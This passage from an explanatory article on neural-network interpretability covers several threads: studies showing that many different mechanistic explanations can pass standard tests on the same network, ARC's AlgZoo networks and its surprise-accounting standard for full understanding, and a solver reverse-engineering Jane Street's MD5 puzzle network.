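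The rest of the newer account is harder to verify. To check it, the researcher set the weights of a similar transformer by hand and reproduced the labelling rule exactly. This proves that the proposed mechanism can work, but the trained network may use a different one. The researcher also pointed out that if the newer account is right and the older one is wrong, a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing.

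### Tens of thousands of explanations for one XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network would pass standard tests of mechanism. They trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation had to state which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network computes and which units compute them.

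Researchers usually search for such explanations in one of two ways. Some look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the same answers when run alone, and then interpret its units. Others begin with an algorithm and look for units that behave like its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried both, using three standard criteria:

| Criterion | What an explanation must do to pass | Number that passed |
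|---|---|---|
| Circuit error | The circuit, run alone, matches the network on every validation input | 85 circuits |
| Consistent mapping | Each unit in such a circuit behaves like a logic gate applied to the units before it | 45,543 interpretations |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Swapping a value has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm | 159 placements of two algorithms |

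The first unit in the sum network for XOR has more than one interpretation. It outputs x₁ + x₂, which is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 at (1, 1). The unit computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as true. The second unit outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners, so it computes AND.

The network's next step can rule out one of these interpretations. If both units compute AND, they are both false at (0, 0) and at (1, 0), but XOR has different values there, so no final gate could give the right answer. If one unit computes OR and the other AND, the final gate "OR but not AND" gives XOR. Checking the output therefore removes the ambiguity in this network, but in the larger network an average of 536 combinations per circuit passed the same kind of check.

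Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, using the same kind of swap as the comparison of networks A and B. For example, we can run the sum network on the input (1, 0) but replace the second unit's output with 1, its output at (1, 1). The matching change in the algorithm is to set AND to true. The algorithm then returns false, and the network's score falls from 0.5 to −1.5, so they agree. Méloux and colleagues counted only placements with perfect accuracy.

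They say that most of these explanations are incompatible, but they count two explanations as incompatible if the two use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. The total of 45,702 therefore includes many that differ only in location, and the number of distinct algorithms is much smaller. Still, both algorithms they tested passed perfectly, which is enough to show that the criteria don't single one out.

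Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the method that begins with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that begins with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

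They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and searched its last few layers, which were small enough to enumerate. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

### Does it matter that explanations are not unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest several replies to their result. The least strict is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different entities but make the same predictions.

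Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to a single one in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing between rival explanations by a wider set of criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity and *unification*, and finds that current methods often neglect these two.

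A more promising suggestion is to require an explanation to account for every unit, including the ones it leaves out. Currently, a circuit can pass just by giving the right answers, even if the full network relies on other units. Under the stricter standard, the investigator would also have to show why the excluded units don't matter. This would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, but Méloux and colleagues did not show that it would leave only one. They also recommend testing each explanation in several ways.

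The interchange test can be even weaker than this. Researchers often don't expect one unit to represent one step of an algorithm, so before making swaps they transform the units' outputs with a function called an *alignment map*. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be any nonlinear function. Roughly, if a layer's outputs differ for every input, a powerful enough map can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's steps itself.

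Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The untrained models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough map, the models matched an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy. Allowing only linear maps avoids this trivial result, but assumes that networks store information linearly, which is not always true. An investigator who reports a perfect interchange score therefore has to say what kind of map produced it, and should check that the same map fails on an untrained network.

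### Evidence from language models

Méloux and colleagues tested only tiny networks, so the problem might have disappeared in larger ones. Three studies from 2026 suggest that it persists, but they disagree about how serious it is.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that five language models use to copy a sequence of words. They repeated the search with common and rare words and found 75 circuits, which looked different from one another. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism. As a check, they trained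 small networks to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the two-names task. Mahale varied seven choices that a researcher has to make when looking for a circuit, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect, using only options from published methods. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits also behaved differently.

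The two results may be compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the search method the same and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. The circuits found by one method could be interchangeable, even if other methods define importance differently and so find circuits that do different things. Mahale's circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size, so they were not arbitrary. The study covers one model and one task.

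Yavuz ran a narrower test, which is easier to interpret, on three models that answered riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Replacing the outputs of 12 selected units with their outputs on a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Similar replacements changed the preferred answer on 28 of the 32 riddles tested. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer on their own. Neither subset should therefore be called "the" mechanism, although each replacement has a real effect.

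### Which claims are at risk

The boundary is still certain. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found all describe one network with one set of weights, and solving its score region by region gives one boundary. An explanation that implies a different boundary is wrong about the network's function, and an investigator can show this with a single input.

Some of the 85 circuits may fail in this way. Méloux and colleagues tested them on XOR validation data, which lie at or near the four corners of the square. Two circuits that agree there could still disagree at (0.5, 0.5), as the sum and difference rules do. Testing the circuits across the whole square might eliminate some of them. But it couldn't eliminate rival interpretations of one circuit, because calling a unit OR instead of AND doesn't change the circuit's score at any point.

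The result of an intervention is also a fact about the network. In network B, for example, replacing one unit's output with its value at (0, 0) changes the class at (0.4, 0), however one interprets that unit. But many such facts together still don't establish a claim like "the network computes OR, then AND, then combines them". An investigator who makes such a claim should say which rival explanations they tested and which swaps ruled them out.

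Knowing the mechanism matters for editing the network, but usually not for predicting its answers. Networks A and B have the same boundary on the unit square, where an input is positive if x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.5. Doubling the output weight of the first unit in each lowers this threshold to 0.25 in A and 0.17 in B.

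## How large a network can be read in full

An investigator can be certain of a small network's boundary even when the mechanism behind it is uncertain. As networks grow, the boundary also becomes hard to read while they are still quite small. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC failed to understand it fully.

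ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a sequence of numbers and return the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, the right answer is the position of the 3. These networks are *recurrent*, meaning they process one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step.

### A network with ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has two hidden units, a and b. Both units start at zero. After each new number x, the network updates them:

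- new a = ReLU(w₁₁a + w₁₂b + u₁x)
- new b = ReLU(w₂₁a + w₂₂b + u₂x)

After the last number, the network computes one score for each position as a weighted sum of a and b, and picks the position with the higher score. It has two input weights, four recurrent weights, four output weights and no biases. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

A version that ARC built by hand shows how this can work. Its input weights are 1 and −1. Each unit has a recurrent weight of −1 on itself and 1 on the other unit. The score for position 0 is a − b and the score for position 1 is b − a.

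1. After x₀, a = ReLU(x₀) and b = ReLU(−x₀). One of them is zero, and a − b = x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative.
2. After x₁, a = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and b = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
3. The scores are therefore x₁ − x₀ for position 0 and x₀ − x₁ for position 1.

For the sequence 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks position 0. It is right whenever the two numbers differ.

The trained network has less tidy weights. ARC first rescaled the network's units so that the input weights became exactly 1 and −1, which doesn't change its answers. Each unit's recurrent weight on itself then lay between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other unit was at least 1. The output weights had the same signs as in the hand-built version.

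D is the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0, so the decision boundary is where D = 0. Because the network has no biases, doubling both inputs doubles D and leaves the same units active. Every linear region is therefore a wedge with its point at the origin, and the edges between regions are rays.

To see the wedges, take the hand-built network and change its recurrent weights from −1 to −0.8 and from 1 to 1.2. (These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the same conditions as the trained weights.)

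| x₀ | x₁ | Units active at the end | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2x₀ | a | 1.6x₀ − 2x₁ |
| Positive | Between 0.8x₀ and 1.2x₀ | Both | 4x₀ − 4x₁ |
| Positive | Below 0.8x₀ | b | 2.4x₀ − 2x₁ |
| Negative | Above 0.8x₀ | a | 2.4x₀ − 2x₁ |
| Negative | Between 1.2x₀ and 0.8x₀ | Both | 4x₀ − 4x₁ |
| Negative | Below 1.2x₀ | b | 1.6x₀ − 2x₁ |

Each of the four wedges with one active unit lies entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and D has the correct sign throughout. The line runs through the two wedges where both units are active, so the network can make mistakes only there. It makes none here, because both coefficients in D have magnitude 4. If the weight of 1.2 were 1.202, D would be 4.004x₀ − 4x₁ in those wedges and the boundary would move to x₁ = 1.001x₀. The network would then get the sequence 1, 1.0005 wrong.

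In the trained network, the two coefficients match to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The boundary's slope therefore differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, which tilts the boundary by about half that many radians. The wrong answers fall in two thin slivers, one on each side of the origin, with a total angle of about 1/2,048. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution that is equally dense in every direction, so the error rate is this angle divided by the full circle, which is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. ARC measured an error rate very close to this.

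### What ARC counts as full understanding

ARC derived the figure of 1 in 13,000 from the weights, without running the network on examples. ARC calls such a figure a *mechanistic estimate* and treats a good mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation of why the network performs well.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how mechanistic estimation differs from ordinary testing. Suppose a rough analysis of a network's weights suggests that its average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only those 100 outputs as 1, unless something in the weights explains why the network would also return 1 on the other inputs.

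A mechanistic estimate should still be at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, sampling 10,000 random sequences gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. For the ten-parameter network, a few operations on the weights gave an estimate as precise as one from tens of thousands of samples.

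The advantage can be much larger for rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. An investigator who knows the three conditions can calculate this by multiplying their probabilities, but would need to sample around 10¹⁸ inputs to see a single failure.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds a stricter test, which measures how much an explanation leaves to chance. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) *bits* of surprise, so correctly predicting a fair coin toss carries one bit. The total is the surprise in the facts the explanation relies on plus the surprise that remains once those facts are known.

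ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs, which returns "true" on all 256 possible inputs. Each answer could have been "false", so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which returns "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and brings the total, explanation plus remaining surprise, down to about 107 bits. A fuller explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the final OR always returns "true". Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

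For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges with one active unit | 4 |
| The match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two other wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left after these checks | About 0 |

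The total is about 40 bits. (The four bits in the second row may be unnecessary. In those wedges, D is a multiple of wx₀ − x₁, where w is the size of one recurrent weight, so the comparison follows from the checks in the first row.)

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. Nobody has measured that number for this network. But training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges nearly equal, and this accounts for more than half of the 40 bits, so ARC is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

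### Why listing regions fails as networks get deeper

ARC checked the six wedges more or less one by one, but it would not accept this method as an explanation of a much deeper network. Each unit in a single layer adds one straight fold, while another layer can fold the whole pattern again.

The function g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) has two straight pieces between 0 and 1: it rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy of g gives four pieces, because the second copy rises and falls once while its input rises and again while its input falls. Ten copies in a row have 20 hidden units and give 1,024 pieces. A classifier that compares the result with 0.5 would change its answer 1,024 times between 0 and 1. With 20 units in a single layer, a network can divide a line into at most 21 pieces.

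A recurrent network gets deeper with every number it reads, because each step works like another layer. The ten-parameter network has two units and runs for two steps, which gives four on-or-off states and at most 16 patterns, but only six regions exist. Four units and three steps allow up to 4,096 patterns. The 432-parameter network has 16 units and runs for ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸. These are upper limits, and a trained network will have fewer regions.

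Even a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁸ regions would be too many for ARC's standard. The optimisation behind a network can't exceed the number of bits needed to store its weights, which is 13,824 for the 432-parameter network at 32 bits per weight. An explanation that used one bit for each of 14,000 regions would therefore fail. As ARC points out, visiting so many regions would also make the method slower than sampling.

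### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

The two larger networks have the same design:

| Parameters | Hidden units | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC still worked through regions, but it used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of calculations. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. They were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

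Listing regions was no longer feasible for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for groups of units with a recognisable job. Units 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other units, and with their weights rounded to whole numbers they follow these rules:

- new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
- new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the maximum of all the numbers before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Units 6 and 7 use these values:

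- new unit 6 = ReLU(unit 2 − x)
- new unit 7 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x)

For the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, the units take these values:

| After reading | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

At the end, unit 7 holds the overall maximum minus the latest number, 5 − 2 = 3. Unit 6 makes the same calculation but leaves out the number just before the latest, so it holds 3 − 2 = 1. The two units differ because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 3, so 5 is the largest number and 3 is the second-largest. Unit 1 leaves out the number one place further back.

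ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and computes the maximum of the other nine. It has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time.

The analysis of the trained network stalled here for several reasons. The five units above have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network, so the hand-built network doesn't explain how the trained one does the task. Rounding the weights also introduces errors that grow as the analysis moves to more complex units, and ARC has not accounted for them. As a result, it has no adequate estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights. ARC says that matching random sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

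### Progress since January 2026

A commenter on *AlgZoo* found a simple formula that approximates units 1, 6, 7 and 8. Each unit's value is roughly a multiple of the largest number so far plus a multiple of the second-largest, and the multipliers depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these units, but closer to 95% on some subsets of the data. It doesn't cover most of the other units, and the commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce it.

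Martin Keane studied the whole network. When he set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference from the smaller numbers. Disabling almost any unit reduced the accuracy sharply. He proposed that the network records position in a pattern that rotates with each step, plus a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

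A reply asked Keane to use this to estimate the accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's behaviour. He then found that the pattern of active units is quite stable after a large input. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps combine into one linear formula, which differs for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Ten positions give 90 ordered pairs, which is far more manageable than a full list of regions. But the formulas hold only where the usual pattern occurs. Keane wasn't sure that he had done what the reply asked for, and his comment gives no accuracy estimate.

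ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for ordinary layered networks that haven't been trained. The method passes summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, from layer to layer without running the network on any input. It needs wide layers, and its estimates get worse as the network gets deeper. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and the work has yet to be extended to trained networks. When ARC later announced a contest to improve on the method, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

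### A large network that someone designed

Whether a network is readable depends on more than its number of units. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it does. The network takes text and returns 0 for almost every input. It has thousands of layers, and one solver, a university student named Alex, first represented it as a graph of about 2 million nodes.

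Alex saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. He started with the last two layers, which use this expression for whole numbers v and x:

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

Each comparison equals 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The network makes 16 comparisons, adds the results and subtracts 15, so it returns 1 only if all 16 numbers match a list stored in its biases.

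He then simplified the rest. Many units only passed on a value from the previous layer, so he merged them with their neighbours without changing the network's output. Others could never receive a negative input, so he removed their ReLU. These steps reduced the graph to about 75,000 nodes. He worked out the range of values that each node could take, and passed the problem to software that searches for inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions. After a day the software had reduced the problem to 20,000 variables, but it got no further.

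A plot of the layer widths showed Alex that they repeated 32 times, in blocks of 48 layers. This was a clue, because many *hash functions*, which scramble text into a fixed-length number in a way that is hard to reverse, work in repeated blocks. He compared the network's internal values with the outputs of several common hash functions, and MD5 matched.

Alex also found that the network's values differed from MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters. He matched the network's units to the variables of the MD5 algorithm and traced the difference to the first seven layers, which stored the text's length incorrectly. Jane Street hadn't known about this bug. Other solvers worked out how about 20 of the layers carry out addition.

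The network follows a short rule. It returns 1 if the MD5 hash of the text equals the stored number, apart from the effect of the bug on long texts. Anyone can use the rule to predict the answer for a given text, but not to work out which text gives a 1, because MD5 is hard to reverse. Alex found the text by trying pairs of English words, after a first attempt failed because his list of 10,000 words was too short.

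Several features made this network easier to read than ARC's 432-parameter one. Its whole-number weights allowed exact simplifications, so no errors built up. The same block recurred throughout, so understanding one copy helped with the others. Its units corresponded to the steps of a published algorithm, so Alex could run the algorithm alongside the network and compare the two. Training need not produce these features. In one of Casper's challenges, the network had not learned the program that generated its labels.

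A network designed to be readable can become unreadable during training. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks whose architecture follows the steps of a known algorithm, and whose weights can be set to carry out exactly those steps. Ordinary training generally moves the weights away from those values, even though the architecture stays the same. The paper suggests controlling both the architecture and how the weights change during training.

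Another option is to train networks with mostly zero weights, so that each unit has only a few connections to trace. The five units that ARC could read in its 432-parameter network had few strong connections, which supports the idea. But the benefit depends on the task. In Chu and colleagues' clothing classifiers, making the weights non-negative and mostly zero removed nearly all the regions for one pair of classes but only a few for the other. A readable network may also need more units. ARC's hand-built network for sequences of ten numbers has 22 hidden units, while the trained one has 16.

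### Is ARC's standard too strict?

Researchers don't agree on what it means to understand a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists this as an open question, along with whether one behaviour should have only one valid explanation. ARC has arguably learned a good deal about the 432-parameter network. The running-maximum units are a real finding, and it seems odd to call the network unexplained only because nobody has derived its accuracy from its weights.

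ARC researchers reply that studies of networks often leave a messy part unexplained, and it is then unclear whether that part matters. An accuracy estimate shows whether it does. If the five units explained the network's success, an investigator could use them to calculate how often it should succeed.

ARC's standard is also less demanding than proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower limits on the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, and the shorter proofs gave looser limits. ARC instead assumes that parts don't interact unless someone has pointed out a reason to think they do, just as people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros without a proof. ARC's estimates for the same transformer were much closer to the true accuracy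 than the proven limits.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, raises a different objection, that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights only record the fact. A method that tries to explain everything therefore has to decide what to accept as given, and the researcher thought nobody knew how to do this. Surprise accounting offers a partial answer, since it accepts a plain list of memorised facts when no other explanation has a lower total. In a later comment on the post, a defender of ARC's approach wrote that the plan had become more concrete and no longer seemed to need a method for dividing effort between facts in this way. That claim will be tested by whether the methods work on trained networks.

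For someone who only wants to predict a classifier's answers, ARC's standard is stricter than necessary in one respect. The rule "it picks the second-largest number" predicts 95.3% of the 432-parameter network's answers, and people can discover it without the weights. They need the weights to say in advance which sequences make up the other 4.7%. The standard is also too loose in one respect, because an explanation could meet it without helping a person identify those sequences. ARC expects full explanations of most networks to be too complex for people to follow, and intends them for an algorithm to use.
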